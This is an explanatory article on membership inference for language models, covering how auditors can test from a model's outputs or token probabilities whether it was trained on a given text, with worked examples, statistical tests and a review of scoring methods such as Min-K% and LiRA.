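# Testing whether a language model was trained on a given text from its outputs alone

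## Alice, Bob and what an auditor can see

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its developer sets its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on a very large collection of documents. Developers of commercial models seldom publish the full contents of that collection. Membership inference is the task of working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in the collection. Texts in the collection are called members, and all others are called non-members. Computer scientists first studied the problem as a privacy risk, because learning that a medical dataset contains a patient's record can already reveal something about the patient.

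Others now want the same answer. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits such as Getty Images v. Stability AI and New York Times v. OpenAI, in which rights holders allege that developers trained on their material without permission. People who maintain benchmarks, the standard exams for models, need to know whether a developer trained on the questions, because a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Developers who release their weights want to enforce the licence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a licence term that is hard to police from outside, Meta's requirement that products using its Llama 3 models display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3".

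### How training leaves a trace

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words: after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, it records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Most membership inference relies on this scoring.

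Suppose Alice's novel contains the words "She walked down to the old harbour crane", and that after "She walked down to" a model gives the next four tokens these probabilities: "the" 0.5, "old" 0.25, "harbour" 0.1 and "crane" 0.02. Each probability takes the preceding words as given, so the probability of the whole phrase is their product, 0.00025. Products of this kind shrink towards zero as texts get longer, and researchers therefore add logarithms instead:

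ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.1 + ln 0.02 = −0.693 − 1.386 − 2.303 − 3.912 = −8.294

This sum is the log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens, four, gives an average of −2.074 per token, which can be compared across texts of different lengths. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, which here is exp(2.074), or about 7.95. A model that spread its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 8. The word "crane" accounts for almost half of the log-likelihood. In longer texts too, a few surprising tokens account for much of the score.

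Training directly reduces this quantity. Jurafsky and Martin describe how the training program takes a passage, looks up the probability the model gave to each true next token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. If training on Alice's novel raised the probability of "crane" from 0.02 to 0.2 and left the other three tokens unchanged, the perplexity of the phrase would fall from 7.95 to 4.47. In a real training run, the effect on one text is usually much smaller. Earlier studies cited by Kuditipudi and colleagues followed individual sequences through training and found that a sequence's likelihood jumps after the first exposure, then drifts back towards the average as the model trains on other data.

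Low perplexity is only a hint that a model was trained on a text. Boilerplate and proverbs have low perplexity under any competent model, whether or not its developer trained it on the copy at issue. Alice has to show that Bob's model predicts her text better than it would have without training on it.

### Three different accusations

Papers in this field borrow the names Alice and Bob from cryptography. Alice is the auditor, who owns a corpus or a model. Bob deploys the suspect model or publishes text that may have come from it. The papers differ in what Alice suspects.

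In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau et al., 2026), Alice provides a dataset and suspects that Bob trained on it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024), she runs a chatbot and suspects that Bob fine-tuned (further trained) his model on text the chatbot wrote. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' paper, she has trained an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and suspects that Bob's chat service or social media bot runs on a derivative of it. Here she tries to reject the innocent explanation that Bob's model or text is statistically independent of her training run.

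One of these accusations can be true while the other is false. Bob might download the same public documents as Alice and train a model from scratch. He has then trained on her texts, but his model is not derived from hers. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined a real pair of this sort from Pythia, a family of research models with public training data. The two models were trained separately on versions of the same corpus, one with duplicates removed. A test that looks for traces of the order of the training examples detected the deduplicated run's order in the model from that run, and almost no trace of it in the other model.

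Documents can also score like members when Bob never copied them. If he fine-tunes Alice's open-weight model, the resulting model may still give her documents raised probabilities because she trained on them, and accusing him of copying them would be false. With generated text, as Sander and colleagues mention, crowd workers whom Bob pays to write training examples may use a chatbot without telling him, so Alice's outputs can enter his data even if he has never opened an account with her.

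Even the score on a single passage is ambiguous, because a model assigns high likelihood both to text it was trained on and to text it wrote. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under idealised assumptions, the probability of a text under the model divided by its probability under human writing in general is the best possible statistic for detecting either case. In their experiments, methods ranked similarly on both tasks (rank correlation about 0.7), and Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, did best on both. So if Alice finds a passage online that Bob's model predicts unusually well, the model may have trained on it or written it. She needs outside facts, such as a publication date earlier than the model, to tell which.

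### Four levels of access

Alice has the least information when she sees only text that Bob has published. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this the observational setting. She does not know the prompts behind the text, or even whether a language model produced it, and she cannot compute any probability under Bob's model. She can measure how much his text overlaps with her documents and compute the probability of that text under her own models.

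At the next level of access, Alice can send prompts of her choice and read the replies. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, describe this as the usual position of people who use ChatGPT or Claude. Alice can check whether a reply reproduces her text. She can also estimate a word's probability by repeating a prompt and counting how often that word comes next. If she sends "She walked down to" 100 times and "the" comes next 48 times, her estimate is 0.48. This method is unreliable for rare tokens. If the true probability of "crane" is 0.02, there is about an 82% chance that ten requests will never produce it, and "crane" was the word that mattered most to the score. Niu and colleagues took 100 samples per word on open models but only ten on proprietary ones, to contain the cost.

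Counting replies can also give Alice distorted probabilities, because most services use a setting called temperature to reshape the model's distribution before drawing from it. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02.

With token probabilities, Alice can compute the log-likelihood and perplexity of any text exactly, in a single pass. Some interfaces return only some of these probabilities. The option described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives log probabilities for the tokens in the model's own reply and for at most five likely alternatives at each position; Bouaziz and colleagues cite a later limit of twenty. This isn't enough for Alice to score her own document, because an improbable word in it may not be on the list. The test in *Winter Soldier* avoids this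 problem by checking only whether a particular token is among the top few.

The fullest access Alice could have is to the weights of Bob's model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access in AI auditing, ranks weights strictly above log probabilities, because anyone who holds the weights can compute the probabilities. Weights would also let her inspect the model's internal activations, compute gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights) and fine-tune a copy, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). If Bob has published his weights, Alice can compute any token probability she needs; otherwise, she depends on what his interface returns.

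Papers use different names for these levels of access. Niu and colleagues use "black-box" only for access to replies alone and call access to token probabilities "gray-box". *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, a 2026 paper on detecting training data about particular entities, classes access to token probabilities as "score-based black-box" and calls the stricter setting "label-only". The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) criticizes some research for claiming a black-box setting while using a gray-box one. Before relying on a method, Alice should check which inputs it needs rather than go by the name of its setting.

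### From a score to an accusation

A hypothesis test measures how surprising the evidence would be if an innocent explanation, called the null hypothesis, were true. The evidence is summarized in a single number, the test statistic. Suppose Alice writes 100 versions of a paragraph that differ only in a made-up reference number, publishes one at random and keeps the other 99 private. She then computes the perplexity of all 100 under Bob's model and finds that the published version has the lowest. The null hypothesis is that nothing in Bob's training depended on which version she picked. If that is true, she was equally likely to have picked any other version, so the chance of this outcome is 1 in 100. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one Alice observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that Bob is innocent, which also depends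 on how likely he was to have used her text in the first place.

Alice must also decide in advance how small a p-value she will act on. If she accuses whenever it is 0.01 or less, her false positive rate, the share of innocent Bobs she accuses, will be at most 1%. The share of guilty Bobs she catches is the test's power, or true positive rate. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

Researchers often summarize this trade-off with one number, the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

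The AUC is the wrong measure for an accusation because it averages over thresholds nobody would use, including those that accuse half of all innocent people. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed that averages can mislead in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They attacked an image classifier with the simplest method, which calls an example a member if the model's error on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% of images it was most confident were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members at all. Its successes came from recognising non-members. They contrast it with a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everything else. That attack would have an AUC barely above 0.5, even though all its confident accusations would be correct.

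They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes this measure at 1% as the fraction of members an attack finds when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of non-members. An example shows why the fixed rate has to be low. Suppose Alice tests 1,000 models, ten of which trained on her text, with a test that detects half of those ten. At a false positive rate of 5%, she makes five correct accusations and about fifty wrong ones. If the test still detected half at 0.1%, she would make about one wrong accusation.

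The common attacks on language models fall far short of this standard when the comparison is fair. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six of them on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, taking members and non-members from the same shuffled corpus. Every AUC fell between 0.487 and 0.513. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing gives 1%, ranged from 0.6% to 2.5%. The 2.5% came from an attack called MoPe on the smallest model, where its AUC was 0.487, slightly worse than chance.

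Attacks that use far more compute do better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to learn how scores behave with and without a given text in the training data. Their attacks still did not reach an AUC of 0.7 against models trained with one pass over their data, at the usual ratio of data to model size. Repeating the data helped the attack. For one small model, making two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Even at 0.744, a random non-member outscores a random member about a quarter of the time, so the attack is far too weak to support an accusation over a single text.

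A low false positive rate also means little if Alice measures it on the wrong non-members. Wang and colleagues describe this problem in WikiMIA, a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 as non-members. A simple word-counting classifier with no access to any language model identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones. Alice runs the same risk if she compares her published essays with ones she wrote last month. Retraining Bob's model many times without her text would measure the false positive rate directly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that she cannot do this for a large commercial model, because she does not know the rest of the training data and the retraining would cost too much even if she did.

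## Stating the null hypothesis and the assumptions behind it

An accusation against Bob rests on a claim about how his model would have scored Alice's text if he had never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues make this exact with a thought experiment. Bob has collected a dataset that includes her text, and he flips a fair coin. On heads he trains on everything; on tails he deletes her text and trains on the rest, D₀. The null hypothesis is that the coin came up tails. If T(f, x) is the test statistic for a model f and her text x, and Alice accuses Bob whenever it falls in some range S, her false positive rate is

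Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is drawn from Train(D₀).

Train(D₀) is Bob's training procedure run on the data D₀. Training involves chance, so the same data could have produced many different models. The formula holds the text fixed and varies the model, so estimating the false positive rate would take many models trained on D₀, and Alice has only Bob's finished model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can give a believable false positive rate for any membership inference attack on a production model, including attacks not yet invented.

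Researchers can get closer when a developer publishes everything, as the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) did with the data, recipe and random seeds of its model OLMo 2 1B. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training with some documents swapped in. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose at random which document in each pair to include. AI2's own run otherwise used the same data in the same order, so it shows how the model scores those documents without having trained on them. Even with such a close comparison, for documents the model had seen once, comparing their likelihood under the two models gave an AUC of 0.767 and identified 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. That 1% is a rate over documents, and one extra model would not be enough to estimate the rate over models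 that Zhang and colleagues define.

### Three substitutes for the missing models

Most proposals keep Bob's one model and vary the texts instead. Alice usually gathers texts published after the model's cutoff date, when Bob stopped collecting training data. Bob cannot have trained on these texts, so she runs her test on them and counts how often it flags one.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which this count is far from the rate she needs. The test statistic is the loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token, and Alice accuses Bob when it is below 0.5. Suppose that half of the models Bob could have trained on D₀ happen to have a loss of 0 on her text and the other half a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. Alice would then accuse an innocent Bob half the time, but she would estimate a false positive rate of 0 because the newer texts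 all have a loss of 1. More texts would not help, because she would still be measuring a single model, which might be one of those with a loss of 0 on her text. The numbers are artificial, but Alice cannot tell from one model whether she is in a situation like this.

As the WikiMIA benchmark showed, newer texts also differ from older ones in ways that have nothing to do with training. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) show how large the resulting error can be. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on half the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. When they used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, a simple loss-based attack had an AUC above 0.95. With the unused half of the Biden titles, the AUC was about 0.6, so most of the attack's apparent advantage over guessing came from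 the change of administration.

Alice might therefore look for non-members that resemble her text. Zhang and colleagues discuss work by Meeus and colleagues on OpenLLaMA, an open model with a cutoff in February 2023. Meeus and colleagues took papers posted on arXiv in the month before the cutoff as likely members and papers from the month after as non-members, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that this can remove the difference in distribution, but they object that it leaves Alice with little to test. She can make a case only for texts published just before the cutoff, and Bob may not have trained on any of those. The cutoff is the date of the newest data in the whole collection, so he could have downloaded arXiv a year earlier. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, so a model is less likely to have memorised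 them. Finally, some supposed non-members may have been in the training data, because developers sometimes update a model without changing the official cutoff date. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include material from after the cutoff.

The third substitute is text that Alice wrote but never published. Maini and colleagues, who developed dataset inference for language models, suggested that a newspaper could treat a published article as a random pick from its earlier drafts. If Bob's model predicts the published version much better than the drafts, he probably trained on it. But the published version isn't chosen at random. It is usually more polished than the drafts, which may make it easier for a model to predict. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that differences in topic between blog posts were enough to make dataset inference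 falsely identify posts as training data. The paper also warns that authors could deliberately supply unrepresentative held-out text, meaning text known not to have been in the training data, in order to accuse a developer falsely.

Zhang and colleagues see a more serious problem with using drafts, which is that the published text influences other documents in the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was just as likely to appear. The drafts would then be perfect counterfactuals. Now suppose Bob removes every excerpt of the books from his data before training. His model will still predict the published text better than the Leo Osborne version, because it has trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Alice would wrongly accuse him of training on the books. To measure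 the false positive rate properly, she would have to replace Harry with Leo everywhere on the web, undo the books' influence on popular culture, and retrain the model.

Training on related documents can have a large effect on a text's log-likelihood, even when nobody wrote them in response to the text. Banaei and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of arXiv papers they had never inserted was 0.042 nats per token higher in their model than in AI2's (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). They attribute this gain to training on other papers from the same source. Inserting a particular paper added only another 0.023. If Alice looked at her own paper's raw gain, she could easily mistake the effect of training on similar papers for the effect of training on hers.

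### The rank bound

Zhang and colleagues' way out is to put the randomness in the text, as Alice did when she published one of 100 versions of a paragraph. In general, she draws her text x uniformly at random from N candidates, publishes only that one and later scores all N under Bob's model. The rank of x is the number of candidates, including x itself, that the model predicts at least as well as x. If the model f is independent of her draw, then for any k,

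Pr[rank of x ≤ k] ≤ k/N.

To prove this, we fix any model f. At most k candidates can have rank k or better, because if more than k did, the worst-predicted of them would have more than k candidates predicted at least as well, counting itself, and its rank would be greater than k. Since Alice's draw is independent of f, x is equally likely to be any of the N candidates, so the chance that it has rank k or better is at most k/N. This bound holds for every f, so it also holds on average over the models Bob might have trained.

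With N = 1,000 candidates and k = 10, Alice accuses Bob if her published text ranks tenth or better, so her false positive rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. If her text ranks third, the p-value is 0.003. She needs no information about Bob's data, training procedure or model size. She does need enough candidates, because the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/N.

The "bad" model does not raise the overall rate of false accusations above 1% here, even if the troublesome text is among the 1,000 candidates. Alice has a one in a thousand chance of drawing that text, in which case she will accuse an innocent Bob half the time. If she draws another candidate, the troublesome text can only push hers down the ranking. The guarantee covers Alice's whole procedure, including the draw, so she loses it if she draws again after seeing the scores.

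The bound depends on the assumptions that the draw is uniform and that the model is independent of the draw. Newspaper drafts violate uniformity because the editor chooses which version to print. Rowling's imaginary list satisfies uniformity but violates independence, because the name she drew influenced thousands of other documents.

### When Alice has not drawn anything

Most texts that people want to test are already public, and nobody drew them at random from a list. Alice can still rank her text among comparison texts, but she then has to assume exchangeability, which a random draw would have guaranteed. Exchangeability means that if Bob did not train on her text, swapping its score with that of any comparison text would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged.

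Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, build a test on this assumption. With N comparison texts, which they call controls, the p-value is

(1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

If Alice has 999 controls and nine of them score at least as high as her text, the p-value is 10/1,000, as in the example above. The proof is also nearly the same, because under exchangeability her text is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. But a random draw makes the texts exchangeable by design. Without one, Alice has to argue that her controls match her text in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score.

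Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, find the same divide in image generators. Their test shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among real images and checks whether a model's output resembles the true training images more than random relabelling would produce. The test is exact when the training and held-out images come from a random split of one pool. They had no such split for Stable Diffusion, so they used training images that the model had not memorised as controls and called exchangeability an assumption. They also ran the test on these controls, as a diagnostic, not a proof. A careless choice of comparison can produce many false positives. When they judged each image by ranking it among random images, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls, about a quarter.

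### Randomness that someone can vouch for

Alice has a much stronger case if she can point to an actual random choice that could have affected Bob's model only through training. The people who made that choice have to vouch for it.

Alice can be that person herself if she places a random mark in her text before publication. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to every article. There are a billion possible numbers, so Alice would score the real one against a random sample of the unused ones. Bob can reasonably ask whether she picked the number after looking at his model's scores. Her best answer is a record she cannot have altered, such as a list of candidates and the result of the draw, deposited with a third party before publication. She must also be able to say that the mark did not spread. A string hidden in a web page's code, which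 only crawlers are likely to read, is safer than a number that readers quote along with the article. A planted string like this is called a canary, and Zhang and colleagues treat the secret key of a text watermark as another form of canary.

A random held-out split is only as trustworthy as the evidence that it was made at random. If Alice wrote 2,000 exercises and published a random half, she has to show how she chose them. If she relies on the training and test splits of a public benchmark, its maintainers have to vouch for the splits, and they may be unable to. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) points out that such splits may differ in difficulty or construction, and a test can pick up those differences instead of training. Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by flipping coins within matched pairs. An author can do the same by writing exercises in pairs and flipping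 a coin to choose which one to publish. Even with randomisation, students may post worked solutions to the published half, and Bob's model may then predict those exercises better even if he never downloaded Alice's files.

The order of training examples is a further source of randomness, and the developer of the original model must vouch for the shuffle. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' setting, this is again Alice, who trained the open-weight model that she thinks Bob has adapted. Nobody would arrive at the same shuffle by chance, and people don't write reviews or fan pages about a shuffled sequence. The shuffle is also easy to check if the developer published the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, before Bob's model existed. But others can reuse a published order, as Banaei and colleagues did when they reconstructed AI2's sequence from its seed and trained their own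 model on the same data in the same order, apart from the swapped documents. A model trained in this way is not independent of AI2's shuffle, whoever trained it. If Alice bases her accusation on order, she should therefore ask whether Bob could have trained on her data in the same order without starting from her weights.

### What it means to train on a text

The thought experiment with the coin assumes that deleting a text from a dataset is well defined. Zhang and colleagues themselves ask whether the null hypothesis should cover datasets that contain a near copy. If Bob deletes Alice's article but keeps a news aggregator's lightly edited version, in one sense he has not trained on her text, but his model may have learned almost all of it.

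Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines a writer who wins a court order for a developer's ten trillion tokens of training data. The writer still has to decide what to search for. An exact search misses copies with different capitalisation, paraphrases and translations. Developers usually look for shared runs of characters or tokens, called n-grams when they have a fixed length n. The criterion was an overlap of 50 characters for GPT-4 and eight tokens for Llama 3. Comparing texts by meaning would find more, but Liu considers it too much computation for trillions of tokens. He argues that the definition should match the consequences people care about, and that membership also involves a text's close neighbours in the data and where they came from.

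Cooper and colleagues define membership more broadly than exact copying, but still precisely. They fix a passage length and a tolerance, and count a passage as a member if the training data contains anything within that tolerance of it. One experiment used 50-token passages and allowed up to five token edits. By this definition, a single book can contain both members and non-members. Their control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a novel that was published after Llama 3.1's cutoff but repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The poem was almost certainly in the training data, so those lines count as members. Leaving them among the controls would raise the score that a candidate has to beat, which would reduce the test's power but not cause false accusations.

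Even a careful search for overlaps needs a cut-off. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words and removed 156 of their candidate documents. They note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

Authors who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it had been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could learn to do this from a book's Wikipedia page and other writing about it. So Alice should decide whether she is claiming that Bob took a particular copy from her website, that his data contained long passages of her text from any source, or that it contained something based on her text. She can seldom tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on the copy on her website or an identical copy elsewhere, unless she gave each outlet a version with its own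 mark. For a copyright complaint about copied passages, near-verbatim membership is probably the right definition. A benchmark maintainer has reason to prefer a broader one, because training on paraphrased questions can also inflate a model's score.

### Whether "cannot prove" is too strong

Cooper and colleagues dispute that a valid test must sample from models trained without the text. Their null hypothesis keeps Bob's model fixed and treats the candidate text as one more draw from the population of control texts. They argue that tests comparing Bob's model with reference models also need exchangeability, in this case between the models, and that differences in training hardware alone can break it. They say both approaches are a best effort in practice. An auditor who compares texts can at least choose the controls herself and inspect them.

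This answers part of the objection. The "bad" model threatens a claim about one fixed text, whereas Cooper and colleagues' guarantee is an average over candidates chosen by the same rule as the controls. But Alice usually has one particular text, which she may have picked because it looked suspicious. If she screens 1,000 unused essays at a false positive rate of 1%, the test will wrongly flag about ten, and any of these would look damning on its own. Cooper and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to each candidate separately and does not limit false claims across many. They also concede the true false positive rate can exceed the nominal one if the controls score lower than properly matched non-members would.

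Another response is to estimate how badly exchangeability fails and discount the evidence accordingly. Even and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the text alone whether a title was a member, and used its predictions to reweight the non-members. This lowered the inflated AUC for the White House titles from above 0.95 to about 0.6, in line with the fair comparison. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) uses similar predictions to obtain lower bounds on how much a model leaks about its training data. Its guarantee holds if the predictions are exact or err on the cautious side. No test can confirm that they meet this condition, although a better classifier can show that they don't. The method also needs overlap between the two groups. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, the text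 alone may completely reveal which books are members, and then no correction can recover what the model contributes.

Both papers start from texts known to be members and measure how much the model reveals about them, whereas Alice doesn't know whether her text is a member. She could still borrow the idea for the rank bound. If her text was at most c times as likely to be the published one as under a uniform draw, the bound becomes ck/N, so c = 5 turns 1% into 5%. But a value of c would be hard to defend for an article that an editor chose. Even the correct value would not help with Harry Potter, because there other people's writing makes the model depend on the choice.

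Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about the case they describe, in which someone picks an ordinary published text after the fact and offers a closed model's score as proof. Such scores still have value as evidence, so "cannot prove" goes too far if it means they have none. A p-value of 0.001 based on well-matched controls is informative, but the chance that the matching is wrong may be far larger than one in a thousand, and Alice should report that chance alongside the p-value. She can also make a weaker claim, which the evidence supports more easily. If she alleges only that Bob trained on her book or on writing derived from it, a model that learned about Harry Potter from fan pages is no longer a false positive.

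## Scoring a text when the model reveals token probabilities

Even if Alice can get the probability of every token, she still has to separate the small effect of training from the much larger effect of how predictable her text is. The scores researchers have proposed differ mainly in how they estimate the probability Bob's model would have given her text if it hadn't been trained on it.

### Correcting for an easy text

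The simplest score is the average loss, without any correction. For "the old harbour crane", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, the average loss is 2.074, as computed earlier. Alice calls a text a member if its loss is below some threshold. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* that a single threshold misclassifies non-members that are easy to predict as members.

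One correction that needs little computation is to divide the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program that replaces repeated strings with short references. A page that repeats one sentence fifty times has a very low loss under any model, but its compressed size is also very small, so the ratio is not unusually low. In the form that Koike and colleagues give, the score is the total negative log-likelihood divided by the compressed size. Our four words occupy 21 bytes, and zlib's output is 29 bytes because its header and checksum add more than compression saves. The score is 8.294/29, or 0.286 nats per byte. This overhead hardly matters for a passage of normal length. A more serious limitation is that zlib only detects repetition within the text, so it compresses a famous proverb no better than any other sentence of that length.

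A reference model can correct for the proverb, which it will also predict well. Suppose a second model, whose developer did not train on Alice's text, gives the four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.005. The log-likelihood ratio is

ln(0.5/0.4) + ln(0.25/0.2) + ln(0.1/0.1) + ln(0.02/0.005) = 0.223 + 0.223 + 0 + 1.386 = 1.83

Bob's model gives the phrase 6.25 times the probability that the reference model does, and "crane" alone accounts for three quarters of the score. The score could be high only because Bob's model is better, so Alice has to compare this 1.83 with the scores of other texts.

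Finding a good reference model is hard. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most performed poorly, as did all of them combined. Ideally, the reference model's training data would resemble Bob's but barely overlap with it. But developers tend to collect whatever is on the web, so their datasets overlap heavily. If the reference model was also trained on Alice's text, both models will predict it well, and the ratio won't show that Bob's model was trained on it.

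Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, needs no second model. It averages the log-likelihood of only the least probable k% of tokens. The hypothesis is that an unfamiliar text contains a few very surprising words and a text from the training data contains fewer. With k = 50, the score for our phrase is the average for "harbour" and "crane", (−2.303 − 3.912)/2 = −3.11. Shi and colleagues used k = 20. Leaving out the more probable tokens stops them from diluting the score. However, *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a new text made up entirely of common words can still look like training data.

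Min-K%++ also takes into account how open each position was. A probability of 0.02 is ordinary where dozens of words would fit and very low where one word is almost certain. The method therefore replaces each token's log probability with

z = (ln p(token) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution at that position. It then averages the lowest k% of these values. Suppose the model gives ten words a probability of 0.05 each and 25 words, including "crane", 0.02 each. Then z for "crane" is −1. If the model instead gives "wall" 0.98 and "crane" 0.02, z is −7. To compute μ and σ, Alice needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide.

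Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, make a similar correction by subtracting λ times the entropy from each token's loss. The entropy is the average loss of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. With λ = 1, "crane" scores 3.912 − 3.454 = 0.46 in the open context and 3.912 − 0.098 = 3.81 in the context that favours "wall". Lower scores suggest membership. They prove that the correction separates members from non-members more clearly if both groups have the same average entropy, if loss and entropy tend to rise and fall together, and if λ is not too large. The first condition may fail, because training on a text can also lower the entropy at each position. Subtracting the entropy then removes part of the signal, and the correction helps only under further conditions.

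Alice can also keep Bob's model and change the input. The neighbourhood attack replaces a few words to make similar versions of her text and subtracts their average loss from the loss of the original. If the versions have an average loss of 2.6, our phrase scores 2.074 − 2.6 = −0.53. But clumsy substitutions raise the altered versions' loss whether or not Bob trained on the original.

ReCaLL puts known non-members in front of the text and divides the new log-likelihood by the old one. If this prefix lowers the four probabilities to 0.45, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the log-likelihood falls from −8.294 to −9.316 and the score is 1.12. Such a prefix should disturb the model's predictions more for members, giving them higher ratios. Alice would probably use recent writing as the prefix, since Bob cannot have trained on it. But recent writing can help a model predict other recent writing, which lowers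 the ratio for new texts regardless of what the model memorised.

### Training models with and without the text

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, replaces these guesses with a measurement. Hayes and colleagues started from a pool of texts and trained each of 128 reference models on a random half of it, so that about 64 models had trained on any given text and about 64 had not. For each text they fitted one bell curve to its losses under the models that trained on it and another to its losses under the rest. The score is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the loss of the model under test:

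Λ(x) = p_in(loss on x) / p_out(loss on x)

Suppose models trained with Alice's phrase have an average loss of 2.0 on it, models trained without it average 2.2, and the standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups. Bob's loss of 2.074 is then about 1.7 times as likely if he trained on the phrase. For an easier phrase, with averages of 1.7 for models trained with it and 1.9 for those trained without it, the same loss would be strong evidence that he did not train on it. Rita and colleagues describe an "offline" version that needs less computation because it trains only the models without the text, then measures how unusual Bob's loss would be among them. In the first example, about 10% of those models would have a loss of 2.074 or lower.

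LiRA comes closest to the test Alice would like to run, because it uses models trained without the text, as Zhang and colleagues' definition of the false positive rate requires. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 in Hayes and colleagues' experiments on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of them does not explain the result. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Changing the random seed that set the training order could also flip the predictions for individual texts. Hayes and colleagues regard these results as an upper bound on what attacks that need less compute could realistically achieve in the same setting. They did not test models of the size that companies now deploy.

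Alice cannot run LiRA on Bob's model because she lacks his data and cannot afford the dozens of training runs. Rita and colleagues scored similar examples under the one available model, instead of scoring the same example under many models. On small image classifiers, this closed much of the gap to LiRA. The similar examples must be close enough to the original to be about as difficult, but not so close that training on the original also lowers their loss. Nobody can find the right distance without knowing how strongly the model memorised the original. Zhang and colleagues' objection to varying the texts under a single model also applies to this method.

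### Random splits and date splits

Testing a score requires known members and non-members, and the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the non-members. Shi and colleagues built the date-based benchmark WikiMIA from 394 old and 394 new Wikipedia pages about events, so that researchers could use it without a developer's cooperation. On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

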